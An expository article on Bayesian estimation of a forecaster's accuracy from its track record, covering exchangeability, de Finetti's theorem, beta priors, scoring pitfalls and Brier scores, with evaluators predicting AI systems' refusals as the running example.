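# Estimating a forecaster's accuracy from its track record, and what happens when some systems are harder to predict than others

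## Track records, accuracy and exchangeability

A track record is a list of past forecasts and whether each came true. People use it to decide how much to trust the next forecast from a meteorologist, a doctor or a computer program. This requires statistical inference, because the record is only a sample of what the forecaster can do, and the next forecast may not resemble those in the sample. The standard solution comes from Bayesian statistics, in which probabilities express a person's uncertainty and change by a fixed rule as evidence arrives.

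The method can be used to judge evaluators, meaning people, teams or programs that forecast how an AI system will behave. An evaluator might predict, before a test, whether a system will refuse a request or finish a task. In an invented example, an evaluator makes 100 such yes/no forecasts, ten on each of ten systems. A forecast is a hit if it is correct under a rule fixed in advance, and a miss otherwise. The evaluator scores 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 4 hits on the ten systems, for a total of 80.

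An evaluator's general accuracy is different from the chance that its next forecast is a hit, even if 80 per cent seems a natural answer for both. Nobody ever observes general accuracy, whereas the next forecast is a single event about a particular system, and somebody will observe whether it is a hit.

### From accuracy to a count, and back

The simplest description of the evaluator has one number in it. Each forecast is a trial with two outcomes, the chance of a hit is θ every time, and one result has no bearing on another. This θ is the evaluator's accuracy. Any particular sequence with s hits and n − s misses then has probability θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and adding up all the sequences with the same count gives the binomial formula:

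P(s hits in n forecasts) = C(n, s) θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to place s hits in n positions. The probability of scoring exactly 80 out of 100 is about 0.099 for an evaluator with θ = 0.8, about 0.0076 for one with θ = 0.7, and about 0.0012 for one with θ = 0.9.

Someone reading a track record has to reverse this calculation to infer θ, which requires a prior, a probability distribution for θ that expresses what they believed before they saw the record. A crude prior that gives 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 a probability of one third each is enough to show the method. Multiplying each third by the binomial probability above for that value of θ, then rescaling the results to add to one, gives the posterior, the distribution for θ after the record. The posterior probabilities are about 0.07, 0.92 and 0.01, and they describe the forecaster's general accuracy. The predictive probability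 that the next forecast is correct is the average of the three accuracies weighted by the posterior, or 0.794. This is slightly below 0.8 because 0.7 is more probable than 0.9 under the posterior.

Bayes posed the backwards problem in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which Richard Price sent to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death. Bayes asked for the chance that an event's unknown probability lies between two given limits, knowing only how often the event has happened and failed to happen. He imagined throwing a ball onto a level table, drawing a line through the spot where it stops, and then throwing a second ball n times and counting how often it lands on one side of the line. The line's position represents θ. According to Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the formula for the next trial that came out of this work, Laplace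 took up the problem a decade later, apparently independently. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls Laplace's article the first widely read presentation of the method. The influence of past events on the probability of future ones was later one of the two subjects of Laplace's *Mémoire sur les probabilités*.

In Bayes's example, the position of a line on a table defines θ and keeps it fixed. An evaluator who forecasts ten different AI systems has no such line, so the assumption of a single fixed accuracy needs another justification. The usual one is a condition on the hits themselves, exchangeability.

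### What exchangeability requires

Write 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and let X₁, …, Xₙ be the results of n forecasts. The sequence is exchangeable, in the definition that Zabell uses, if

P(X₁ = e₁, …, Xₙ = eₙ) = P(X₁ = e_σ(1), …, Xₙ = e_σ(n))

for every string e₁, …, eₙ of 0s and 1s and every reordering σ of the positions. In other words, the probability of a string depends only on how many hits it contains. With three forecasts there are eight possible strings. The three strings with one miss must share a probability, and so must the three with two misses. The table gives the probabilities under three different arrangements, with H for a hit and M for a miss.

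| Results in order | Independent, θ = 2/3 | Pólya's urn | Three systems of known, different accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 8/27 | 12/30 | 6/24 |
| HHM | 4/27 | 3/30 | 2/24 |
| HMH | 4/27 | 3/30 | 3/24 |
| MHH | 4/27 | 3/30 | 6/24 |
| HMM | 2/27 | 2/30 | 1/24 |
| MHM | 2/27 | 2/30 | 2/24 |
| MMH | 2/27 | 2/30 | 3/24 |
| MMM | 1/27 | 3/30 | 1/24 |

The right-hand column adapts an example from *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?* (Saunders, 2026), an essay on the foundations of models for grouped data. Saunders draws once from each of three urns with different contents. Here the urns stand for three systems on which the evaluator's accuracy is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The results are independent but not exchangeable, because a lone miss is three times as likely to be on the first system as on the last.

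An evaluator's hits have to be exchangeable, even if the events being forecast are not. For example, an evaluator might predict whether a system will refuse each of ten requests, arranged from harmless to dangerous. The refusals will bunch towards the end, so they are not exchangeable. The hits still could be, if the evaluator seems as likely to make a mistake on the second request as on the ninth. Conversely, if the requests are in random order, position gives no information about refusals, but an evaluator who learns from each result will score more hits as the test goes on, so the order of the hits matters.

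Whether results are exchangeable depends on what the person judging the record knows, even in the case of the ordered list. Borderline requests are probably the hardest to predict, so a reader who knows that they sit in the middle of the list should expect the misses there. A reader who sees the same ten results without knowing how the requests were arranged has no reason to expect the misses in the middle.

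### Independence and Pólya's urn

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the more familiar one that trials are independent with a common, known chance. Bayes called events independent when the happening of one does "neither increase nor abate the probability of the rest". Under this definition, learning from a track record requires treating the hits as dependent. If a reader regards them as independent, 80 hits in 100 leave the probability of the next hit unchanged.

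In Pólya's urn, draws depend on each other in this way, but the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its hits and misses. The urn starts with two balls marked "hit" and one marked "miss", and each ball drawn is put back along with a new ball of the same mark. The first draw is a hit with probability 2/3. The second is a hit with probability 3/4 if the first was a hit, and 2/4 if it was a miss. Hit-miss-hit has probability 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 1/10, and miss-hit-hit has probability 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/10. The two products have the same denominators and the same numerators in a different order, as do those for any two sequences of the same length with the same number of hits.

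### De Finetti's theorem

Pólya's urn has no fixed accuracy, since the mix of balls changes with every draw. But an observer who saw only the results could not distinguish it from a different procedure, picking θ once from the distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with density 2θ and then running independent trials with that θ forever. Under the second procedure, the probability of two hits and a miss in a given order is the integral of 2θ × θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1, which is 1/10, as in the table.

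The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this holds generally. For every infinite exchangeable sequence of hits and misses there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

P(a given string with s hits and n − s misses) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ)

The proportion of hits also settles down to a limit as the sequence goes on, and μ is the distribution of that limit.

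So someone who thinks the order of the hits carries no information, however long the run, must reason as if there were one unknown θ with a prior μ on it. They need not believe that the evaluator contains any such number. The theorem doesn't specify μ (the usual choice is a beta distribution, and the density 2θ is one). It also doesn't show that the hits are exchangeable, which is harder to justify than a choice of μ when the evaluator's record covers ten different systems.

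The theorem can fail for finite sequences. If someone publishes ten of the evaluator's forecasts, selected so that exactly eight are hits, and lists them in random order, the results are exchangeable. But every hit makes the next one less likely, and after eight hits any remaining forecasts are certain misses. No prior on a fixed θ can reproduce this. Zabell explains a version with urns that holds for every finite exchangeable sequence. There are n + 1 urns, where urn k contains k hits and n − k misses. One picks urn k with probability pₖ, then empties it at random without replacement. For 100 forecasts there are 101 urns, and the prior is a distribution over the total number of hits. Bayes had come close to this when he argued that, for an event about which one knows nothing, there is no reason to expect any one number of successes in n trials rather than another. That amounts to setting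 every pₖ to 1/(n + 1).

Zabell sees an advantage in the finite version because it uses an observable fraction of successes instead of an unknown chance. In practice the two versions nearly agree when the record could be the start of a much longer exchangeable series. This is roughly the case for a reader who expects the evaluator to keep forecasting in the same way, but not for a reader of a selected list.

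### Checking a reader's probabilities

De Finetti's condition applies to the probabilities of whole sequences, which few people could write down. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026), in *Forecasts and Conditionally I.I.D. Models*, instead study what one can check from a person's probabilities for the next outcome, before and after seeing earlier ones. In a track record, the person is the reader and the outcomes are the evaluator's hits and misses.

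With two periods and two possible outcomes, a model with a fixed unknown θ fits the reader's probabilities if and only if two conditions hold. Symmetry requires hit-then-miss to be as probable as miss-then-hit. Reinforcement requires that seeing an outcome never lowers the probability of seeing it again. Suppose the reader gives 0.8 to a hit on the first forecast and, if it is a hit, 0.85 to a hit on the second. Hit-then-miss then has probability 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Miss-then-hit must also have probability 0.12, so after a miss the reader must give a hit probability 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. Reinforcement also holds, because a hit raises the probability of another hit from 0.8 to 0.85, and a miss raises the probability of another miss from 0.2 to 0.4.

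Symmetry is exchangeability for two forecasts. Reinforcement holds because, when θ is unknown, the probability of a second hit after a first is E[θ²]/E[θ], where E denotes the average over the prior. This ratio is at least E[θ] because a variance cannot be negative. Reinforcement fails for a reader who thinks a miss is "due" after a hit, and for the selected list with its eight hits.

Probabilities over two periods reveal very little about the prior on θ, though. An even chance that θ is 0.6 or 1 gives a probability of 0.8 for a first hit, 0.85 for a hit after a hit, and 0.6 for a hit after a miss. A one-in-five chance that θ is 0.4 and a four-in-five chance that it is 0.9 give the same three probabilities. The two priors differ only from the third period on. After two hits, the probability of another is about 0.894 under the first prior and 0.876 under the second. Fudenberg and Lanzani also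 show that a belief in streaks, the "hot hand" of basketball, is undetectable in two periods, because some model with a fixed θ always yields the same probabilities.

Longer records allow more checks on whether a reader's probabilities are consistent with exchangeability. The probability that the next result is a hit can depend only on the number of hits and misses so far, not on their order. Someone who believes in streaks will usually break this rule by giving a hit better odds after miss-hit than after hit-miss. The reader's probabilities must also imply averages of θ, θ² and so on that could all come from a single prior. These checks only test whether the reader's probabilities fit together, so a reader who passes them all can still be wrong to think that the evaluator's hits are exchangeable.

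### Three judgements about ten systems

When the record covers ten systems, asking whether "the hits" are exchangeable combines three separate judgements: whether the forecasts on one system are exchangeable with each other, whether the systems are exchangeable with each other, and whether the next system is exchangeable with those in the record.

The ten results for the system with 4 hits are exchangeable if their order is uninformative. They would not be exchangeable if the developer updated the system halfway through, or if the evaluator was getting to know it as the test went on. Six misses followed by four hits would be a reason to doubt that they are exchangeable.

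Suppose the reader accepts this for each system separately. The results are then at least partially exchangeable, meaning that swapping results within a system doesn't change the probability of the record, though swapping them between systems might. A reader who assumes only this needs the number of hits for each of the ten systems. A reader who treats all 100 results as exchangeable needs only the total, 80, and would draw the same conclusions if every system had exactly 8 hits, even though three systems account for 13 of the 20 misses in the actual record.

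An intermediate position is to judge the systems exchangeable with one another. This allows the evaluator's accuracy to differ from system to system. We can call this accuracy the system's predictability, though it also depends on the evaluator. Exchangeability requires that the reader, before seeing any results, has no more reason to expect high predictability from one system than from another.

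Saunders illustrates how much this leaves open with an expert who has the same prior for the Democratic share of House seats in every American state. The expert then learns for certain that the Democrats will win every seat in Washington. If the expert's beliefs about the states are independent, only the Washington estimate changes. If one shared parameter governs all the states, the expert must now expect the Democrats to win every seat in the country. Saunders finds both extremes implausible and expects a moderate shift in the other states, but the identical priors alone don't determine how large it should be. Likewise, two readers who initially judge the ten systems alike may disagree about how much ten correct predictions out of ten on one system should raise the accuracy they expect on the others.

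Knowledge about particular members of the group breaks the symmetry. Saunders's expert, if competent, will expect more from Washington than from Oregon, and more from Oregon than from California. Saunders proposes modeling the known differences explicitly and treating only what remains as exchangeable. A reader who knows that one of the ten systems is a minor update of another, or that one is designed to behave erratically, is in the same situation.

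The ten systems may be exchangeable with one another but not with the eleventh. That depends on how the eleventh came to be next. If someone drew eleven systems at random from a list and happened to leave one until last, the other ten are direct evidence about it. If it is next because a developer has just built it by a new method, the reader knows something specific about it, as the expert does about Washington. The ten counts cannot show whether the new method matters, because they all come from systems built in other ways.

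The evaluator's next forecast might concern the system with 4 hits, one of the two with a perfect score, or a system new to the evaluator. Given the same record of 80 hits in 100 forecasts, a reader could reasonably assign a different probability that the forecast is correct in each case.

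## Deciding what counts as a correct forecast

A count of 80 hits in 100 forecasts depends on decisions about what a hit is, what to do with forecasts that never get a clear answer, which forecasts belong in the record, and who judges the outcomes. These decisions can easily change the count by several hits, and a poor choice can make a forecaster with no skill look better than a highly skilled one.

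### Hits, voids and open questions

Suppose an evaluator forecasts that a system will refuse to help someone pick a lock. The system explains how locks work, declines to say how to open one, and suggests calling a locksmith. One judge would call this a refusal and another would call it partial compliance, so they would disagree about whether the forecast was correct. An evaluator who can decide this afterwards will be tempted to decide in favour of the forecast. The evaluator therefore has to write down the scoring rule before the test, including how to treat borderline cases, the exact version of the system, and how many attempts count.

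Even careful rules leave some forecasts without an answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. An expert checked a random 100 of them and found 3 that nobody could answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the named source did not publish the figures for the other two. The researchers estimated that about 4 per cent of their questions were void in this way, compared with about 8 per cent at Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions.

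The treatment of void forecasts affects the measured accuracy. Suppose the evaluator with 80 hits made 106 forecasts, six of them void. Leaving out the six gives 80 per cent, counting them as misses gives 75, and counting them as hits gives 81. Leaving them out is reasonable if the cause has nothing to do with whether the forecast was right, as with a power cut. But if the testing software tends to crash when a system does something unexpected, the crashed runs would mostly have been misses, and leaving them out inflates the accuracy. Readers can spot this problem only if the evaluator reports how many forecasts were void and why.

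Leaving out forecasts that are still open causes a subtler bias. Suppose the question is whether a system will reveal its confidential instructions within a year of release. After three months, the only settled cases are those in which it already has, so "yes" is correct in every settled case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows the question is being graded in 2025 can deduce that the answer isn't "yes", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. The paper reports this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in a test set by Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10 per cent of those in one by Tao and colleagues. It recommends including a question only if every possible answer could be known by the date of the count.

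### Selected and backdated forecasts

Selecting which forecasts to report can make a forecaster with no skill look accurate. Someone who tosses a coin for every forecast has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least 8 hits out of 10. If they make ten batches of ten forecasts, the chance that at least one batch reaches 8 hits is about 43 per cent, and they can publish only that batch. To prevent this, the evaluator can deposit a complete list of the forecasts with someone else before the outcomes are known.

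Backdating is a particular problem when the forecaster is a language model. Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often "backtest" a model by asking it about past events while trying to restrict it to what people knew at an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues show several ways in which this restriction fails. People edit web pages without updating the publication date. Search engines also rank old pages using later information. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gives prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

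Questions written afterwards from news reports can give away their own answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions that Dai and colleagues had produced this way, without giving it any news. It answered over 80 per cent of the yes/no questions correctly, where guessing would have given 50. It got only 55 per cent right on questions from Metaculus. A high score on the news-based questions is therefore weak evidence of forecasting ability.

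People who build forecasting programs know about the leaks but have few alternatives. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 prizewinners from a tournament for such programs. One had found that an archived article contained later edits, just enough to taint the forecast. Another chose test questions on which he had a strong opinion and had seen other programs fail. This may be a sensible way to find bugs, but it doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary questions. Leaks are also a concern when the evaluator is itself a language model. If it forecasts the behaviour of a system already on the market, its training data may have included descriptions of that behaviour.

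### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose a judge misreads a fraction e of the outcomes, whatever the evaluator forecast. A true hit then goes into the record as a miss with probability e, and a true miss goes in as a hit with the same probability. On average the observed hit rate is

θ(1 − e) + (1 − θ)e

For an evaluator with θ = 0.90 and a judge with e = 0.05, the measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. It is lower than the true accuracy because the evaluator has far more hits that the judge can mark as misses than misses that the judge can mark as hits. At θ = 0.5 the two kinds of mistake cancel, and below that the judge's errors make the evaluator look better than it is.

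An error rate of 5 per cent is realistic. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents look up the outcomes of their questions. An expert checked 100 of the questions and found 4 errors: two wrong yes/no answers and two questions that the agents should have declared void. The researchers estimate the error rate at 4.9 per cent, starting from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question on average, which helps explain why people automate it.

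If the judge mislabels hits and misses at the same known rate e, one can correct the observed hit rate by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.05, an observed 0.80 becomes 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers the more general case in which the two error rates differ. It deals with language models that grade answers as right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to hits and misses. A judge who accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones overstates any accuracy below 0.75 and understates any above it. In practice one has to estimate both rates from a sample that people have also graded, and the uncertainty in those estimates adds to the uncertainty in the corrected figure.

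The correction can mislead when the judge makes more errors on some systems than on others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem for comparisons between models. Suppose the evaluator's accuracy is 0.90 on two systems, but the judge errs 5 per cent of the time on the first and 15 per cent on the second, perhaps because that system's answers are long and evasive. The observed hit rates are 0.86 and 0.78. Correcting both with e = 0.05 gives 0.90 and 0.81, so the second system appears harder to predict even though the evaluator is equally accurate on both and only the judge's error rate differs.

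All of this assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the forecasts. A judge who has seen the forecast may favor it in doubtful cases, which raises the observed hit rate in a way that the formulas here can't correct. Hiding the forecasts from the judge is easy and avoids the problem.

### The base-rate trap

Suppose the ten systems in the invented record complied with 90 of the 100 requests and refused 10. Someone who knew nothing about the systems and wrote "will comply" every time would have scored 90 hits, ten more than the evaluator. That score would come entirely from the base rate, which is how often the forecast behaviour occurs. Lopsided base rates aren't unusual. Only 29 per cent of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated had the answer "yes", so a forecaster who always said "no" would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.

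The remedy is to calculate two accuracies, one for the cases where the behaviour occurred and one for those where it didn't. The evaluator's 80 hits might break down like this:

| | System refused | System complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "will refuse" | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Forecast "will comply" | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The evaluator was right in 8 of the 10 cases where the system refused and in 72 of the 90 where it complied, so both accuracies are 0.8. The person who always wrote "will comply" has accuracies of 0 and 1. Adding the two accuracies and subtracting one gives a useful summary, which is 0.6 for the evaluator and 0 for the constant forecast. Random guessing also scores 0 on average, because guessing "will refuse" a fraction r of the time gives expected accuracies of r and 1 − r.

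Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, with the base rate as the weight. If b is the share of requests that the systems refuse, and a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies on refusals and on compliance, then

overall accuracy = b·a₁ + (1 − b)·a₀

On a new set of requests where half end in refusal, the constant forecast's accuracy would drop from 90 per cent to 50, while the evaluator's would stay at 80. This assumes that a₁ and a₀ stay the same, which they might not if the new requests are closer to the borderline.

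The table also shows that the next forecast deserves more trust if it predicts compliance than if it predicts refusal. The evaluator was right 80 per cent of the time overall, but its forecasts of compliance were right 72 times out of 74 (97 per cent) and its forecasts of refusal only 8 times out of 26 (31 per cent). Compliance is so common that even a modest error rate on those cases produces more wrong forecasts of refusal than there are actual refusals.

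Splitting the record leaves only ten cases for estimating accuracy on refusals. Testers can add more requests that are likely to be refused, as long as nobody treats the resulting overall hit rate as the rate for ordinary use. They should also check how often each system refuses, because the two perfect scores may come from systems that never refuse anything.

### Forecasts stated as probabilities

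Evaluators often give a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual way to score this as a hit or a miss is to count a forecast of 50 per cent or more as "yes" and anything lower as "no". This discards most of what the forecaster said. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, runs simulations with 100 questions whose true probabilities are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 per cent, with ten questions at each level. On these questions, a forecaster who reports every true probability will average 75 hits, but so will one who only ever says 51 or 49 per cent, provided each forecast is on the correct side of 50. Aldous calls counting successes an "extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues would use it only as a sanity check. The loss is worst for rare behaviour. If an evaluator raises the chance of a dangerous act from 1 per cent to 40, an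 important warning is lost because both forecasts count as "no".

Calibration differs from accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 60 per cent happen about 60 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts, all at 60 per cent. If 60 of the events happen, its calibration is perfect and its accuracy after the cut is 60 per cent. If 80 happen, its accuracy is 80 per cent, but its calibration is off by 20 points because it was too cautious.

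A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, forecasters give each of 100 cardinals in a conclave a probability of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed one gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 per cent to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners was elected, which is 20 per cent rather than the forecast 10, so the second forecaster is less well calibrated even though the forecasts are more useful. Counting correct answers doesn't separate the two either, because once their probabilities are rounded to yes or no, both have said "no" 100 times and been right 99 times.

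The Brier score does distinguish them. It gives each forecast p a score of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and averages these scores over all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 per cent gives 0.25. In the conclave, the forecaster who says 1 per cent throughout scores 0.0099 and the better-informed one scores about 0.0085.

If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

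p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecast does not affect the first term, and the second is smallest when q = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting its honest estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) breaks down the average score of a finished record without needing the true probabilities. The parts are a term that depends only on how often the events happened, a penalty for poor calibration, and a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For the evaluator who said 60 per cent a hundred times and saw 80 events happen, the first part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the credit is zero because all the forecasts were the same. The total is 0.20.

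The Brier score should replace counts of hits when evaluators who state probabilities are being compared on the same questions, or when a decision depends on the size of the probability. Counts remain the natural choice for plain yes/no forecasts and for estimating the chance that the next forecast is a hit, which a Brier score doesn't provide.

The score can undervalue skill at predicting rare behaviour. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50 per cent and 50 with a base rate of 5 per cent. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves their score on the 50 per cent questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 overall, which is better. If the rare events are the dangerous ones, the first forecaster is probably more useful, so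 rare and common behaviour need separate scores.

### Comparing two forecasters

An impressive score may only mean that the questions were easy. Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* considers an oracle with a Brier score of 0.085. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities could score that well only if the questions were fairly lopsided, with probabilities typically around 9 or 91 per cent. Always forecasting a 10 per cent chance of rain scores 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, but always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days. MacKay points out that rescaling the scores to correct for this also rescales the differences due to skill, and he concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events. Hit rates have the same problem. Statistical models of question difficulty can help if the sets overlap, but it's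 much simpler to give forecasters the same questions.

Even then, 100 questions can rank two forecasters wrongly. If every event has a true probability of 50 per cent, a forecaster who is always 10 points off, saying 40 or 60 at random, has an expected score of 0.26, against 0.25 for a perfect forecaster. But its score on each question is either 0.16 or 0.36, so over 100 questions the random variation in its average is about 0.01, as large as the gap between the two forecasters' expected scores. MacKay calculates that it beats the perfect forecaster about 16 per cent of the time over 100 questions and 2 per cent over 400. In simulations with more varied questions, Metaculus Journal's *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* finds that a forecaster who is off by 6.5 points on average beats a perfect one in about 24 per cent of 50-question contests.

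The problem gets much worse with many contestants. Aldous simulated a tournament with the 100 questions described above and 300 contestants, whose typical error ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose typical error was 5 points smaller than a rival's had about a 75 per cent chance of scoring better, and a 10-point advantage raised that chance to about 90 per cent. Yet the very best never won the whole tournament, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant.

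This happens because the best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores are more spread out, and there are so many of them that a few will have erred in the lucky direction on most questions. Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a probability of 50 per cent, adding up the scores instead of averaging them. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. Contestants whose forecasts are off by 20 percentage points score 29 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.83, so one who is three standard deviations lucky scores about 23.5 and wins.

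The result depends on some forecasters being nearly perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 15 points, the more accurate contestants did become more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. His model also assumes that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. There is also evidence that real tournaments find skill. Mellers and colleagues, whom Aldous quotes, found that the top performers from one year's tournament stayed highly accurate on hundreds of new questions, two years in a row. Someone who picks the best of many evaluators based on 100 forecasts should likewise test the winner on new questions, because the first score probably overstates the winner's accuracy.

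## Estimating accuracy from the counts

Suppose a reader knows only that 80 of 100 forecasts were hits, and has no reason to think that the order of the hits matters. De Finetti's theorem then lets the reader work with a single unknown accuracy θ and a prior on it. The earlier example allowed θ only three values, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A beta prior allows any value between 0 and 1, and finding the posterior takes two additions.

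### The beta prior and its update

A beta distribution with positive parameters α and β has the density

p(θ) = θᵅ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β)

The beta function B(α, β) is the integral of the numerator from 0 to 1, so dividing by it makes the total probability one. Raising α moves the distribution towards 1, while raising β moves it towards 0. The mean is α/(α + β). When α = β = 1, the density is flat, which is the uniform prior. The density 2θ that reproduced Pólya's urn is Beta(2, 1), and its parameters are the numbers of hit and miss balls in the urn at the start.

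The reader updates by multiplying the prior by the probability of the record, θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so apart from constants the result is

θᵅ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁺ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹

This is the numerator of another beta density, so after rescaling, the posterior is Beta(α + s, β + n − s). Each hit adds one to α and each miss adds one to β. Updating after every forecast gives the same posterior as updating once at the end.

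Under a uniform prior, the invented record gives a Beta(81, 21) posterior for θ, with a mean of 81/102, or 0.794, and a standard deviation of 0.040. Given that prior and the assumption of one fixed accuracy, there is a 95 per cent probability that θ lies between about 0.71 and 0.87, with 2.5 per cent on each side of that range.

The posterior mean is a compromise between the prior mean and the observed hit rate. Write κ = α + β for the concentration of the prior and p₀ = α/κ for its mean. Then

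(α + s)/(α + β + n) = [κ/(κ + n)] × p₀ + [n/(κ + n)] × (s/n)

The weights add up to one. A prior with concentration κ counts as much as κ forecasts, so the uniform prior, with κ = 2, has a weight of 2/102 against a record of 100 forecasts. This lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.794.

### From the posterior to the next forecasts

For any given θ, the number of hits in the next m forecasts follows the binomial formula. Since θ is unknown, the reader averages that formula over the posterior. If the posterior is Beta(a, b), the average is

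P(k hits in the next m) = C(m, k) × B(a + k, b + m − k) / B(a, b)

which is the beta-binomial distribution. For a single forecast it reduces to the posterior mean, a/(a + b). With a uniform prior this becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession. Before there is any record, the uniform prior makes every count from 0 to m equally likely, with probability 1/(m + 1), and this is the assumption that Bayes had argued for.

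Laplace used his rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow. Assuming it had risen every day for 5,000 years, he got about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds would be far greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. Similarly, the rule is for a reader who has only an evaluator's counts, and someone who knows how the evaluator arrives at its forecasts may have good reason to depart from it.

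Because θ is uncertain, the number of future hits varies more than the binomial formula predicts. The expected number of hits in the next 100 forecasts is about 79, with a standard deviation of 5.7, compared with 4.0 if θ were known to be 0.794. The difference is small for short runs and grows with the number of new forecasts, m, because an error in the estimate of θ affects every future forecast in the same direction. The variance is the binomial variance multiplied by (a + b + m)/(a + b + 1), a factor of nearly 2 when the new series is as long as the old one.

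### Is one forecaster more accurate than another?

Suppose a second evaluator scored 70 out of 100 on a different set of questions. If we use a uniform prior for each evaluator and treat their records as independent, the posteriors are Beta(81, 21) and Beta(71, 31). The probability that the first evaluator is more accurate is the probability that a draw from the first distribution exceeds a draw from the second. A computer can estimate this by drawing 100,000 pairs and counting how often the first draw is larger. A normal approximation is also good enough for records this long. The posterior means differ by 0.098, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.040² + 0.045²), or about 0.060. The difference is therefore 1.62 standard deviations above zero, which gives a probability of about 0.95.

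The second evaluator's questions may have been harder, though. Giving both evaluators the same 100 questions removes this problem, but then their records are no longer independent, because they will often get the same questions wrong.

With shared questions the reader needs to know which ones each evaluator got right. The questions that both got right, or both got wrong, contribute equally to the two accuracies and cancel in the difference:

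θ₁ − θ₂ = P(only the first is right) − P(only the second is right)

So the comparison depends on the questions where exactly one evaluator was right. If the first evaluator was right on 12 of 14 such questions, a uniform prior on the share it gets right gives a Beta(13, 3) posterior, and the probability that this share exceeds one half is 0.996. The table shows three ways scores of 80 and 70 could arise.

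| How the misses overlap | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Both wrong | Probability that the first is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the same questions | 68 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 0.996 |
| As often as chance would produce | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Never on the same question | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0.92 |

The independent analysis gives 0.95 in all three cases, which is about right in the middle row, too low in the first and too high in the last. The first pattern is probably the most common in practice, because evaluators read much the same evidence. A paired analysis will therefore usually find a real difference with fewer questions than an independent one.

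### Uniform, Jeffreys, Haldane and informed priors

A uniform prior depends on which quantity the reader claims to be ignorant about, even though it seems a natural way to express ignorance. A prior that is uniform for θ is not uniform for θ², the chance of two hits in a row. If all values of θ are equally likely, θ² has a probability of one half of being below 0.25. If all values of θ² were equally likely, that probability would be one quarter.

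Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for constructing priors that gives consistent results whichever scale one uses. For hits and misses, the rule gives Beta(½, ½), which has a concentration of 1 and is highest near 0 and 1. J. B. S. Haldane proposed Beta(0, 0), which is flat on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of θ/(1 − θ). This prior can't be scaled to a total probability of 1, because the area under 1/(θ(1 − θ)) is infinite. It still yields a usable posterior, whose mean equals the hit rate, if the record has at least one hit and one miss.

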